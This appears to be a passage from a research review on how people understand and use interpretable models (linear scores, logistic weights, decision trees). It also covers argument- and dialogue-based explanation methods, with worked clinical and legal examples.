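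The researchers had found these weak points themselves by reading the formula, and note that this would have been harder with a black box. A visible formula evidently helps someone looking for its faults more than someone pricing one apartment after another. Participants also had little reason to look for faults, since they were paid the same regardless of accuracy.

In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who had seen the two-fact formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to its predictions, before they saw those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the formula's weights. If so, a person may agree with a model because she learned from it, and their agreement is then little evidence of how she judged prices before.

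### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked what makes a set of rules hard to use. They invented aliens with their own tastes in food and reactions to medicine, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The rules listed, for example, which foods an alien wanted when it was rainy and the alien was grumpy. Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check one the system had made, or say whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right.

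The researchers varied the number of rules, their length, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of newly defined concepts. A rule set might first define a patient as "fragile" if he is over 80 or lives alone, then use that word in later rules. The table gives the estimated extra time for a correct answer.

| Added to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
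| One line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

New concepts had a reliable effect for both food and medicine, length for only one of them, and repeated conditions for neither. So a designer who shortens a rule set by defining new terms may make it slower to use. People were about 8 seconds faster for food and 13 for medicine when a concept stayed unnamed inside the rules than when it was defined separately. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

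None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers had asked people to put accuracy before speed. But participants were less accurate, and usually slower, when they had to consider a changed case than when they had to predict a recommendation. Only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe fairly capable users.

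### Why weights are hard to use with a logistic curve

The apartment formula adds dollars and gives its answer in dollars. Logistic regression gives its answer as a probability, and the curve that turns the sum into one makes the weights much harder to use. If z is the weighted sum of the facts, including a constant, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Rearranging this gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each weight adds to the logarithm of the odds, so a weight of w multiplies the odds by e^w.

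*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, whose predicted risk of a bad outcome is 10%, and Bob, whose risk is 25%. The model treats anyone at 50% or above as high-risk. If an input with a weight of 1.61 goes up by one unit, each person's odds become about five times as high, because e^1.61 is about 5. Alice's odds rise from 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111 to 0.556, which gives a risk of 0.556 / 1.556, or 35.7%. The same calculation takes Bob to 62.5%, so he becomes high-risk and she does not.

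| Risk before | Risk after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.7% | +25.7 |
| 25% | 62.5% | +37.5 |
| 50% | 83.3% | +33.3 |
| 95% | 99.0% | +4.0 |

The same weight therefore changes the risk by different amounts for people with different starting risks, even though the model only adds up its terms. Someone who reads "1.61" can tell that the risk will rise, but not by how much.

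Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the curve with a straight line,

p′ = 1/2 + z / 5.2

and setting any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. The number 5.2 makes the squared difference between the line and the curve as small as possible. Dividing each weight by 5.2 now gives its effect on the risk, so a weight of 1.61 always adds 31 percentage points until the risk reaches 100%. In their example, Alice goes from 10% to 41% and Bob from 25% to 56%. Strictly, the line also moves their starting points, to about 8% and 29%, so they should finish at 39% and 60%. Alice is still low-risk and Bob high-risk either way.

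This change doesn't require retraining the model. The line crosses 50% where the curve does, so a lender that refuses everyone at 50% or above would make the same decisions with either. On public data about credit and bankruptcy, the line also ranked cases almost as well as the curve, with typical losses in AUC of at most .003. But the line turns every risk below about 7% into 0% and every risk above about 93% into 100%. On one set of loans, about 80% of the predictions from two of the converted models were 0% or 100%. Such a model is no use to a lender that charges different interest at risks of 1% and 6%.

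Dervovic and colleagues tested whether straight-line versions of logistic models help people. They surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and analyzed answers from 36 of them. Participants saw small logistic models beside their straight-line versions, each with a constant and two weights. They were given the output for one case and had to say whether changing one fact would raise or lower each model's output, and by roughly how much.

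Most participants could tell the direction of the change from the sign of the weight, and the straight-line model improved their success rate by only 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the logistic model. When they had to judge the size of the change, it improved the rate by 23 to 50 points. With the logistic models, the most common response was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. Yet most participants said neither kind of model was easier to use, so they had a poor sense of which formulas they understood. Thirteen preferred the straight-line version and one preferred the logistic one.

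These participants build models for a living, but the researchers did not tell them that one of the two models was logistic. Someone who knew could have done Alice's calculation with a calculator. The study therefore shows that even skilled people cannot use the weights well without knowing about the logistic curve, but it does not show how well they would do if they knew. A customer who receives only a list of weights from a lender is in a similar position.

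### What people do with rules and weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first studied how people reach their answers, which success rates do not show. They asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while using either a linear score or a small decision tree. The students tried to predict how an AI model would classify wines or mushrooms from six facts. Then they tried to change one fact by as little as possible so that the classification would change. They did each task first without the score or tree in front of them and then with it.

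The AI model was a neural network, and the displayed scores and trees only approximated it. Rudin objects to this because someone can understand the display perfectly and still be wrong about the network.

The students had several ways of predicting a classification:

- **Rough arithmetic.** Some multiplied each weight by the fact's value and added the results, but rounded heavily and skipped small contributions. One dismissed two of them as "just fractions of the values". Another found the sum hard to judge when it was close to zero.
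- **Judging by sign and size.** Others ignored the actual weights and remembered only which way each fact pointed. If a wine was high in alcohol and low in vinegar taint, they expected a positive total.
- **Tracing branches.** With a tree, students compared one fact at a time with its threshold and followed the branch. Working from memory, they sometimes recalled the wrong fact or threshold.

Some students worked backward from the total to find a change that would alter the classification. One needed to remove 290 from the total, saw that height had a weight of about 90, and worked out that the height had to fall by a little more than 3. Others adjusted the most influential fact until they thought the classification would change, or moved a fact across a threshold at the top or bottom of the tree. Some repeated a change they had made before, which took little effort but might not work for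 the new case.

Only the rough arithmetic resembles calculating a linear score, and even these students shortened it. Someone who judges by sign and size counts each fact in the right direction and weights it approximately, much like the formulas with random weights that Dawes found successful.

### Rules and weights compared in 340 people

The researchers then recruited 340 people online and gave each one rules, weights or a mixture of the two. Another 300 failed questions checking whether they understood the screen and the explanations. The results therefore cover only slightly more than half of those who tried, and people in general would probably do worse.

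Each participant predicted how the network would classify 40 cases, some with the explanation on the screen and some from memory. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The explanation matched the network's classification in 90% of the cases, so someone who applied it perfectly would get 90%.

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting mushrooms, explanation displayed | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predicting mushrooms, from memory | 63.9% | no reliable difference from above |
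| Predicting wine, explanation displayed | 74.8% | no reliable difference from below |
| Predicting wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Changing the classification of wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules helped people a good deal while they were displayed, but much of the benefit disappeared when the display was removed. People who had learned weights did about as well without the display as with it. Whether rules or weights worked better also depended on the subject. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data were less linear than the wine data, and that the mushroom tree had two fewer leaf nodes.

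Changing a classification was much harder than predicting one. People shown weights succeeded in fewer than half of the wine cases, and people shown rules in about a quarter. On mushrooms, the two groups did not differ reliably. These figures depend both on how well people understood the display and on how closely it matched the network. If a participant moved the alcohol level just past the tree's threshold, the tree would change its answer, but the network might not. When the researchers simulated participants, larger changes succeeded more often, which they took to mean that the displays and the network put the boundary in quite different places. Participants who followed the instruction to change a fact as little as possible would therefore often fail. The low score for rules on wine may reflect a tree that imitated the network badly.

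### A model of people's shortcuts

Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned the strategies from the think-aloud study into a computer model of a participant, called CoXAM. For someone doing rough arithmetic, it measures how clearly the contributions point one way. If wᵢ is the weight of fact i and xᵢ is its value, the evidence is

e = |Σ wᵢxᵢ| / Σ |wᵢxᵢ|

The numerator is the size of the total, and the denominator is what that size would have been if every contribution had pointed the same way. The ratio is 1 when all contributions point the same way and 0 when they cancel out.

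We can apply it to the clinic's score by treating the threshold as another term, −5. A patient with only an abnormal trace has the terms 4 and −5, so the ratio is 1/9, or 0.11. A patient with all three signs has the terms 4, 3, 2 and −5, so the ratio is 4/14, or 0.29. CoXAM would predict more mistakes about the first patient.

The chance of giving the answer that the total favors is approximately

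P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ae/ν²))

where the e being raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant, the one in the exponent is the evidence, a is the effort the person makes, and ν is the amount of noise in their thinking. If 2a/ν² is 5, the clinic's patients give 64% and 81%. Doubling the effort raises the 64% to 75%. CoXAM also assumes that people answer at random 5% of the time.

This offers a way to tell apart two people whose policies are the same. Three kinds of patient have exactly two signs, and the ratio for them is 0, 0.09 or 0.17, depending on which two. Someone who adds points should therefore find some of these patients harder than others. A nurse who counts signs gets the same count each time, so she should find them about equally easy. Their mistakes and response times could show which method each person uses.

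CoXAM also models people's limited memory, which is better for items they have used often and recently. This helps to explain why rules were so hard to use without the display. A weight is a single item, but each question in a tree has a fact, a threshold and a branch to remember, so a path through three questions has ten items, including the answer at the end. Someone who recalls each item correctly 90% of the time recalls all ten only 35% of the time. A person who forgets one of six weights can still add up the other five.

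CoXAM chooses a strategy by trading off the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes. It assumes about a second to read an item and two seconds for a mental calculation. In its simulations of people who saw both rules and weights, it favored tracing branches on the wine task because tracing took about 9 seconds, compared with 11 for judging by sign and size, which was slightly more accurate.

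The researchers adjusted three of the model's settings for each participant and compared its fit with that of the displayed score or tree. To measure fit, they added up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a model had given to the 40 answers, so a lower total means better predictions. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) doubles this total and adds a penalty of ln 40, about 3.7, for each adjustable setting.

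| What participants saw | Misfit of the display | Misfit of CoXAM | BIC of the display | BIC of CoXAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, wine | 28.0 | 19.9 | 59.7 | 50.9 |
| Weights, mushrooms | 37.0 | 21.5 | 77.7 | 54.1 |
| Rules, wine | 26.8 | 18.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 |
| Rules, mushrooms | 21.7 | 20.7 | 47.1 | 52.5 |

CoXAM predicted people's answers better than the display in every row. It also did better on BIC in every row except the mushroom tree, which fitted nearly as well with one adjustable setting instead of three. Most people shown that tree seem to have used it much as its designers intended.

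The linear score did much worse. Its misfit was at least 27.7 (40 × ln 2) for both subjects, which is what a model that gave every answer a probability of 50% would have. People could see the formula's whole calculation, but their answers did not follow it closely enough for it to predict them.

The size of this gap partly reflects how the researchers turned the score into predictions. A formula that makes confident predictions is penalized heavily whenever a person gives the other answer. If someone gives the formula's answer in 28 of 40 cases, a version that expected 70% agreement would have a misfit of 24.4, which is better than 28.0 but still worse than CoXAM's average.

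CoXAM's success is also weaker evidence about the strategies people use than about the answers they give. For example, it estimates that people with rules reused an earlier change in about 43% of the cases where they had to alter a classification. Nobody observed them doing so, and another mixture of strategies might predict the same answers. There is better evidence that people use such shortcuts at all, because the students described them while working.

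### How the display changes the way people reason

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a related study by the same researchers, examined explanations of single predictions. Twenty undergraduates thought aloud while predicting an AI model's answers from five facts. Depending on the session, they saw no explanation, how important each fact had been, or how far each fact had pushed the prediction toward one answer or the other.

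Without an explanation, students sorted the cases using a few facts that seemed to matter. Among those who saw each fact's importance but not its direction, some recalled earlier cases that were similar on the important facts, while others worked out the missing directions and added up the results. A few looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the facts themselves, which is a mistake because a fact's importance depends on its value. When the display showed both the size and direction of each fact's contribution, all the students added up the contributions, usually starting with the longest bars.

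The same kind of person can reason by comparison or by addition, depending on what the screen shows. The computer model in *CoAX* starts from memory of past cases and gives more influence to similar and recent ones, while CoXAM starts from weights and rules. Both fitted people's answers better than the standard machine-learning stand-ins they were tested against, which suggests that neither addition nor comparison is the only natural way to judge such cases.

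It also makes it harder to test whether weighted models match human reasoning. If people in an experiment see signed contributions and then add them up, they may be doing so only because of the display.

### Intuition, prior beliefs and overreliance

The participants in most of these experiments knew little about the subject, but people who use models in ordinary settings have opinions about it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023), Valerie Chen and colleagues asked people to think aloud while they decided whether to accept an AI model's predictions. Participants drew on intuitions about the right answer, about which facts should matter, and about what an AI model is likely to get wrong. They overrode the model when one of these intuitions gave them a reason to.

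Explanations that listed the influence of each fact did not improve people's decisions and made them more likely to accept wrong predictions. Explanations that showed similar cases worked better. A list of influential facts can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong, because the facts are usually relevant. If a model overprices an apartment and the explanation lists floor area and number of bathrooms, a reader will probably agree that both affect the price. But the list does not help the reader judge whether three bathrooms are worth that much in a one-bedroom apartment.

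More detailed explanations may make people more likely to rely too much on a system. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and others of systems that advise clinicians. Very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance, while short explanations or none prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

One remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by asking participants to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Such designs reduced overreliance compared with simply displaying an explanation, but participants liked them least. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, seeing the weights did no harm once people had made their own estimates.

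Prior beliefs can also distort what people learn from a model. In *Expl(AI)ned* (2023), Kevin Bauer, Moritz von Zahn and Oliver Hinz had real-estate professionals estimate listing prices for German apartments. Some saw a model's predictions along with how much each fact about the apartment influenced them. These explanations changed how people weighed the facts, including in related tasks. But people changed their beliefs more readily when an explanation agreed with what they already thought, so their misconceptions could persist and even grow. A static explanation can't be adjusted to its reader's beliefs, which is one reason other researchers turned to explanations that people can question.

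### Unfamiliar cases and expert readers

Experimenters kept participants from relying on prior knowledge because, if participants had already known the answers, the researchers could not have told what the rules and weights contributed. Bin Rawshan and colleagues called the two kinds of mushroom Type 1 and Type 2 instead of edible and poisonous, so that people would have to use the explanation. Lage and colleagues made their tasks about aliens for the same purpose.

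But experts differ from these participants mainly in what they know. A newly defined concept slowed people by six seconds in the alien experiments, but "heart failure" may barely slow a cardiologist, who reads it as one familiar idea. She may also recall a rule easily because she knows why it has that threshold, whereas someone who has learned that Type 2 wines have more than 0.5 of something has only the number to remember.

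Expertise does not always make people better at interpreting a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used displays of additive models like the one for pneumonia, along with another common method of explanation. The data scientists tended to trust the displays too much, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed. They were experts in modeling but may have known little about the cases. The real-estate professionals knew their subject but still held on to some mistaken beliefs.

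Tests with anonymous labels also don't measure whether experts can object to a model, which is the main thing a readable model lets them do. They measure whether people can apply a rule, but a rule can be easy to apply and still be medically absurd. The neurologists who rated the dementia rules gave lower ratings to lists that counted wrong answers as signs of health. They would have had no grounds to do this if the outcomes had been labelled Type 1 and Type 2 and the questions about the date and the address had been unnamed measurements.

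## Explanations built as arguments and dialogues, 2019 to 2026

A cardiologist who thinks a displayed rule is absurd cannot challenge it if the display is static. Some computer scientists have therefore designed explanations that work as arguments or dialogues, so that a user can ask for a different reason or dispute the one given. Several took their requirements from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; published in a journal in 2019), which reviews how people explain things to one another and draws on over 250 social science publications on explanation.

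### Why this and not that

Miller thought that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps everyone else. He highlighted four findings:

- People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative.
- They rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick out one or two, and their biases affect which ones.
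- Causes explain better than probabilities. A statistical pattern is unsatisfying unless something explains the pattern itself.
- Explaining is social, and what someone says depends on what they think the other person already believes.

The alternative determines which facts are relevant. Suppose the clinic refers a 70-year-old woman with an abnormal heart trace and no chest pain. A colleague who would have sent her home needs to hear about the trace and her age, while one who would have sent her straight to the emergency department needs to hear that she has no chest pain. The linear score gives both colleagues the same numbers (4 for the trace, 0 for chest pain and 2 for age) and doesn't cover emergencies.

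People often confuse such contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe the smallest change to a case that would alter the result. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that the difference is less clear when only two answers are possible, as at the clinic. It also argues that the alternative answer should come from the user's own reasoning, whereas some methods take the model's nearest different answer.

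A user who disagrees with a decision may want to change any of three things:

- **The account given.** She asks for another reason, or for a comparison with a different alternative.
- **The facts of the case.** She corrects an entry, or tries a different value to see what would happen.
- **The rule.** She changes what a fact counts for, either in this case or in every later one.

An interactive program can let people ask about a decision without letting them add information it lacks. For example, a doctor may be able to ask questions about the clinic's score but not enter the fact that the patient fell off a ladder. She then understands the decision better but still thinks it is wrong.

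### Weight of evidence

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, turned findings like Miller's into requirements. An explanation should compare the model's answer with the alternatives and show why the model ruled out each of them. It should also come in simple parts, use quantities people understand, and include only the most relevant facts. Their method measures how strongly a piece of evidence e favors one hypothesis h over its opposite:

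ln O(h | e) = ln O(h) + ln [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

O stands for odds. The equation starts with the odds before anyone saw the evidence and adds a term called the weight of evidence, which is positive if the evidence is more likely when h is true than when h is false.

Suppose one in five patients at a clinic has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. One finding is six times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it, and another is half as likely.

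| | Odds multiplied by | Added to the log odds | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | | −1.39 | 0.25 | 20% |
| First finding | 6 | +1.79 | 1.50 | 60% |
| Second finding | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.75 | 43% |

Together the findings favor the disease by 3 to 1, but the disease is so rare that the patient probably doesn't have it. Someone who forgot how rare it was would put the chance at 75%. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues keep the starting odds separate from the evidence because even experts often make this mistake. Many other explanation methods don't show the starting odds.

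The method uses the same arithmetic as a linear score with a constant and two weights, but it lets the user choose the comparison. A doctor could ask how strongly a fever favors flu over a cold, instead of over all other possible illnesses. When there are many possible diseases, the method rules them out in groups, for example by explaining first why the illness is viral and then which virus is most likely. This eases the conflict between covering every alternative and mentioning only what is relevant. Changing the comparison gives the user a different explanation without changing the facts or the model.

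A finding's weight also depends on which findings the method has already counted. If two findings always occur together, the one counted first gets all the weight and the other gets none. A reader could easily conclude that the second finding is medically irrelevant.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people's confidence naturally follows log odds. That doesn't mean people can interpret log odds shown on a screen, and most of the AI practitioners Dervovic and colleagues tested couldn't judge the effect of a logistic weight. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who had tried their tool. Most had used it successfully, though some struggled with the idea of starting odds.

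Miller's point about causes is a more serious difficulty. A doctor can't learn from a multiplier of 6 why the finding goes with the disease. In the pneumonia records, asthma would have had a weight in favor of survival, and the method would not have shown that intensive care was the reason.

### Claims with unstated premises

In 2020 Sweden's public employment service introduced a neural network that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and uses the prediction to recommend support. Caseworkers saw ten factors that had influenced each prediction, such as the length of unemployment, but not how each factor had affected it. One caseworker complained of not understanding "what tilts the scale". Berman (2026) opens his University of Gothenburg doctoral thesis, *What do you base that conclusion on?*, with this case and asks how people would have explained such a judgment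 in conversation.

Berman studied medical experts explaining their judgments without AI, and lay people discussing personality assessments with its help. He then rewrote these exchanges as conversations between a person and a program to identify what the program would need to do. People often gave a claim and a reason but left out a premise connecting the two, which makes the argument an enthymeme. Berman developed a way to extract such arguments from generalized linear models, which include logistic regression.

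An example based on the clinic's score is "She should see a cardiologist because her trace is abnormal," a claim with one stated reason. The listener has to supply the premise that an abnormal trace counts toward a referral. The score supports this premise because the trace has a positive weight. The argument is short, contains no numbers and sounds like something a doctor would say.

Listeners may also supply a false premise. They might conclude that an abnormal trace alone is enough, although it is worth only 4 of the 5 points needed. Adding "and she is over 65" prevents this mistake. If the threshold were 7 points, a doctor could truthfully say that a patient's age counted toward her referral, and a listener would probably infer wrongly that age can change whether a patient is referred.

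Berman wants listeners to draw only conclusions that correctly reflect the model's reasoning. In a design workshop, orthopedic surgeons could correctly interpret the explanations given by a decision tool for spinal surgery, and found them informative. Surgeons know which premises are medically sensible, so the result may not carry over to jobseekers.

Berman also built a formal framework for the conversation that follows. It covers chains of inference, questions the program cannot answer, and questions that rest on a mistake, such as asking why the clinic did not refer a patient it did refer. The user's questions determine which part of the explanation comes next, while the model's weights stay fixed. Berman lists as a limitation that the framework does not provide backing for its general premises, so someone who asks why an abnormal trace should count at all would be in the same position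 as a student asking MYCIN about tetracycline.

### Arguing from past cases

Lawyers often support a general premise by citing an earlier case. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, treat a model's training records as past cases and its latest output as a new ruling to defend. They illustrate the method with disputes in which the owner of a trade secret accuses another company of misusing it. The first three facts below favor the owner, and the other three favor the defendant.

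| | Past case 1 | Past case 2 | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the owner | yes | no | no |
| Defendant bribed an employee | no | yes | yes |
| Owner took security measures | yes | no | yes |
| Information was obtainable elsewhere | yes | yes | no |
| Product could be reverse-engineered | no | no | yes |
| Owner had told outsiders | yes | yes | yes |
| Winner | owner | defendant | owner, according to the model |

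A past case settles a new one if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. Neither past case does so here, so the program constructs a debate and plays both sides. The proponent defends the model's output by citing case 1, and the opponent can attack in three ways:

- The opponent objects that nobody deceived the owner this time. The proponent replies that bribery is also a dishonest way to get a secret.
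- The opponent objects that the product could be reverse-engineered. The proponent replies that this is much like being able to get the information elsewhere, which did not stop the owner from winning case 1.
- The opponent cites case 2, which the defendant won. The proponent replies that, once both substitutions are made, case 1 matches the new case exactly.

The debate shows that anyone defending the ruling has to accept that bribery is as bad as deception and that reverse-engineering is no better a defense than availability elsewhere. A lawyer who rejects either assumption can therefore identify exactly where she disagrees.

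The program uses only the training records, the output and the direction in which each fact counts, so the debate does not describe how the model reached its output. Prakken and Ratsma say that their explanation can differ completely from the way the model works. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) describe such methods as presenting the assumptions under which a decision can be justified. This states the purpose more clearly than Wick and Thompson did for reconstructive explanation. It also answers one of Rudin's objections, since the debate is not presented as a copy of the black box. A user could still mistake a convincing argument for the model's own reasoning.

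The proponent also wins too easily. Prakken and Ratsma prove that he has a winning strategy whenever some past case has the same outcome and shares a fact that favors that outcome. If he has no better reply, he can assert that the differences between the cases don't matter. Winning is therefore no evidence that a decision was right, so a user has to look at how much the proponent assumed.

Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on records of mushrooms, telecom customers and applicants to graduate programs. With the full sets of records, more than nine in ten cases had a past case with no relevant differences, so there was nothing to debate. On average, between 77 and 106 past cases were equally good to cite, which makes the choice rather arbitrary. Among the telecom customers, more than half of the records conflicted with another record, because someone with even stronger reasons to leave had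 stayed, or the reverse.

Predictions that are harder to defend may sometimes be more likely to be wrong. For graduate admissions, 95% of a classifier's correct predictions needed no debate, compared with 69% of its wrong ones. For telecom customers, the figures were 97% and 94%, a gap too small to be much use. Prakken and Ratsma had no human participants, and they left it to future work to let users contribute their own knowledge and values.

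The method inherits two restrictions from research on legal reasoning. Each fact must always favor the same side, so the program could not represent Slovic's Broker A, who liked a high dividend only when profit margins were falling. The theory also generally assumes that past cases are consistent with each other. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) extends another argument-based method to collections of conflicting cases.

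### Explaining while deciding

In all these designs the model has already reached its answer. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, instead make explanation part of reaching a decision. Their game is a set of rules for a discussion between experts, who may be people or programs, and it gives them three different ways to question a statement:

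- A participant who accepts a statement but doesn't see why it is true asks for an explanation.
- A participant who doesn't accept it asks for a justification.
- A participant who doesn't understand one of its terms asks for a clarification.

Requests for explanation and for justification call for different replies, but MYCIN answered both by printing the same rule. A student puzzled by the tetracycline rule, for example, would want an explanation, while a doctor who thought the rule was wrong for the child she was treating would want a justification.

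In an invented sample discussion, a psychologist describes a 48-year-old woman with fatigue, constipation, weight gain, drowsiness, dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease, and suggests depression. The family doctor asks for a justification. An endocrinologist proposes an underactive thyroid and notes that the woman has no headache or back pain, which are common in depression. When asked to justify this diagnosis, the endocrinologist cites the dry skin and the family history. The psychologist concedes that this may be right and suggests thyroid tests.

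The psychologist had supplied both facts that counted against his own diagnosis. Their importance changed when someone offered another account that explained them, as happened with the bloodstained socks at Simpson's trial. A score with fixed weights would have had to include both facts, correctly weighted, from the start.

The participants can change almost anything because they are not working with a fixed model. They can add facts, ask for different reasons, and replace the recommendation. The discussion ends only when everyone agrees to close it. When the others first try to close it, the psychologist insists on discussing one more blood test, but drops the idea after hearing why the endocrinologist thinks it is unnecessary.

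The game records every move, and the record can later be used to explain the recommendation to the patient or her physician. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that the experts reveal only as much of their reasoning as they choose to. The record would show which reasons came before the psychologist changed his mind, but not whether he changed it because of those reasons or because he deferred to a specialist. It is therefore a good source of justifications but a less certain guide to how the experts reasoned. Shaheen and colleagues based the rules on requirements they gathered for discussions among medical experts, and a small user study of a prototype supported the design.

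### Changing the facts of a case

Users can also question a decision tree in a simpler kind of dialogue, by asking what would happen under different conditions. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that translates a tree into sets of linear constraints, such as "age is over 65", and lets users add their own. The tool then works out which paths through the tree are still possible.

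In an example from the ReasonX paper, a tree predicts that a cup of water will be liquid if the temperature of the room plus the warmth from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees Celsius. Most methods can explain only a fully specified case, such as a room at −10 with a heater that adds 20. ReasonX can take the room at −10 and leave the heater's warmth unspecified. It calculates that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. If the user states that the heater can add at most 50, the range shrinks to between 10 and 50. With a maximum of 5, there is no solution. Removing the limit and running the query again restores the wider range.

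This solves the problem with the clinic's tree that asked for the heart trace first. A nurse could enter a 70-year-old's age and chest pain and leave the trace blank. Every remaining path leads to a referral, which she would have missed by reading the tree from the top, so she doesn't need to wait for the laboratory.

The tool can rule out suggested changes that make no sense, such as making an applicant younger. Users can include the answer to one query in the next, and a query can involve two models, such as a tree before and after retraining. This gives users much more freedom than a printed path through the tree. But State and colleagues designed the interface for machine-learning developers, and a physician would probably need someone to write the queries. When the tree only imitates a black box, the answers can also be wrong about the black box wherever the two differ.

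Adding constraints follows classical logic, although it resembles the way people revise conclusions. Once every remaining case leads to a referral, further constraints can't change that. Byrne's participants, by contrast, withdrew a conclusion after reading about the library's opening hours. The nurse also can't tell the tool that the patient's pain began with a fall, because the tree doesn't include that fact. She can vary the case only in terms the tree already uses, and doing so doesn't change the rule.

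### Arguments with strengths

Quantitative argumentation allows a user to bring in a consideration that nobody listed. Each argument starts with a base strength, usually between 0 and 1, and may support or attack other arguments. A formula then turns the base strengths into final ones. One common formula, DF-QuAD, first combines all the attacks on an argument into a single number A, and all its supports into S:

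A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

If b is the argument's base strength, its final strength is

b + (1 − b)(S − A) when S is at least as large as A

b − b(A − S) when A is larger

So support closes part of the gap between b and 1, and attack removes part of b.

Suppose the clinic replaces its score with a graph of this kind. The conclusion "refer this patient" has a base strength of 0.5, and the clinic refers anyone for whom its final strength is 0.5 or above. A 70-year-old man has chest pain, which supports the conclusion with a strength of 0.6, and a normal trace, which attacks it with a strength of 0.3. A doctor then adds that the man's pain began when he fell off a ladder, which attacks the conclusion with a strength of 0.6. A nurse replies that the man woke up with the pain, before he climbed the ladder. Her argument attacks the doctor's with a strength of 0.5, which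 reduces the strength of the doctor's argument from 0.6 to 0.3.

| | Support (S) | Attack (A) | Final strength | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain and normal trace | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 | refer |
| The doctor mentions the fall | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.44 | do not refer |
| The nurse answers the doctor | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.545 | refer |

In the second row, the attack value is A = 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. Attack now exceeds support by 0.12, so the conclusion loses 12% of its base strength and falls to 0.44.

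The clinic had no rule about falls, so the doctor has changed how chest pain counts in this patient's case, which goes beyond correcting a fact. If the clinic also applies her argument to later patients, she has changed the rule for them too.

Someone still has to decide how strong each argument is. If the doctor's objection had a strength of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the conclusion would fall only to 0.51 and the clinic would refer the patient. The formula doesn't determine which number is right, and the doctor could choose 0.6 because she knows it produces the decision she wants.

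### Whether the strengths change as people's opinions do

The reasoning in this example is defeasible. The clinic withdraws its conclusion even though nobody has shown that it was wrong about the patient's chest pain or age, and returns to that conclusion when the nurse answers the objection.

The effect of an argument also depends on the arguments already made. With chest pain as the only argument, the referral would score 0.8, and the doctor's objection would lower that by 0.30. Because the normal trace has already weakened the case for referral, the same objection lowers the score by only 0.21. A weighted sum would subtract the same amount both times. Reducing the effect of a later objection is reasonable when it overlaps with an earlier one, as repeated objections often do, but DF-QuAD reduces it by the same proportion even when the two are independent.

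In other ways the formula behaves unlike the people in the experiments. The order of the arguments does not affect the final strengths, whereas the order of the same 100 statements strongly affected the verdicts of Pennington and Hastie's students. Influence in the clinic's graph also runs only from the arguments to the conclusion, but the students in the Quest case changed their ratings of the arguments as they leaned toward a verdict. Designers usually avoid letting the conclusion affect the arguments in this way because the strengths may then never settle. The formula is closer to how Simon and Read think people should reason than to how they found people reasoning.

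The formula also stays the same however many arguments are added. When the doctor hears about the ladder, she may reconsider how much weight to give chest pain in older patients, but the program never changes a base strength by itself. It recalculates only after a person has revised something, so any movement toward reflective equilibrium happens in the user's thinking. That may be a sensible division of labor, but it means that if the changing numbers resemble someone's changing opinion, this is partly because the user revised the inputs.

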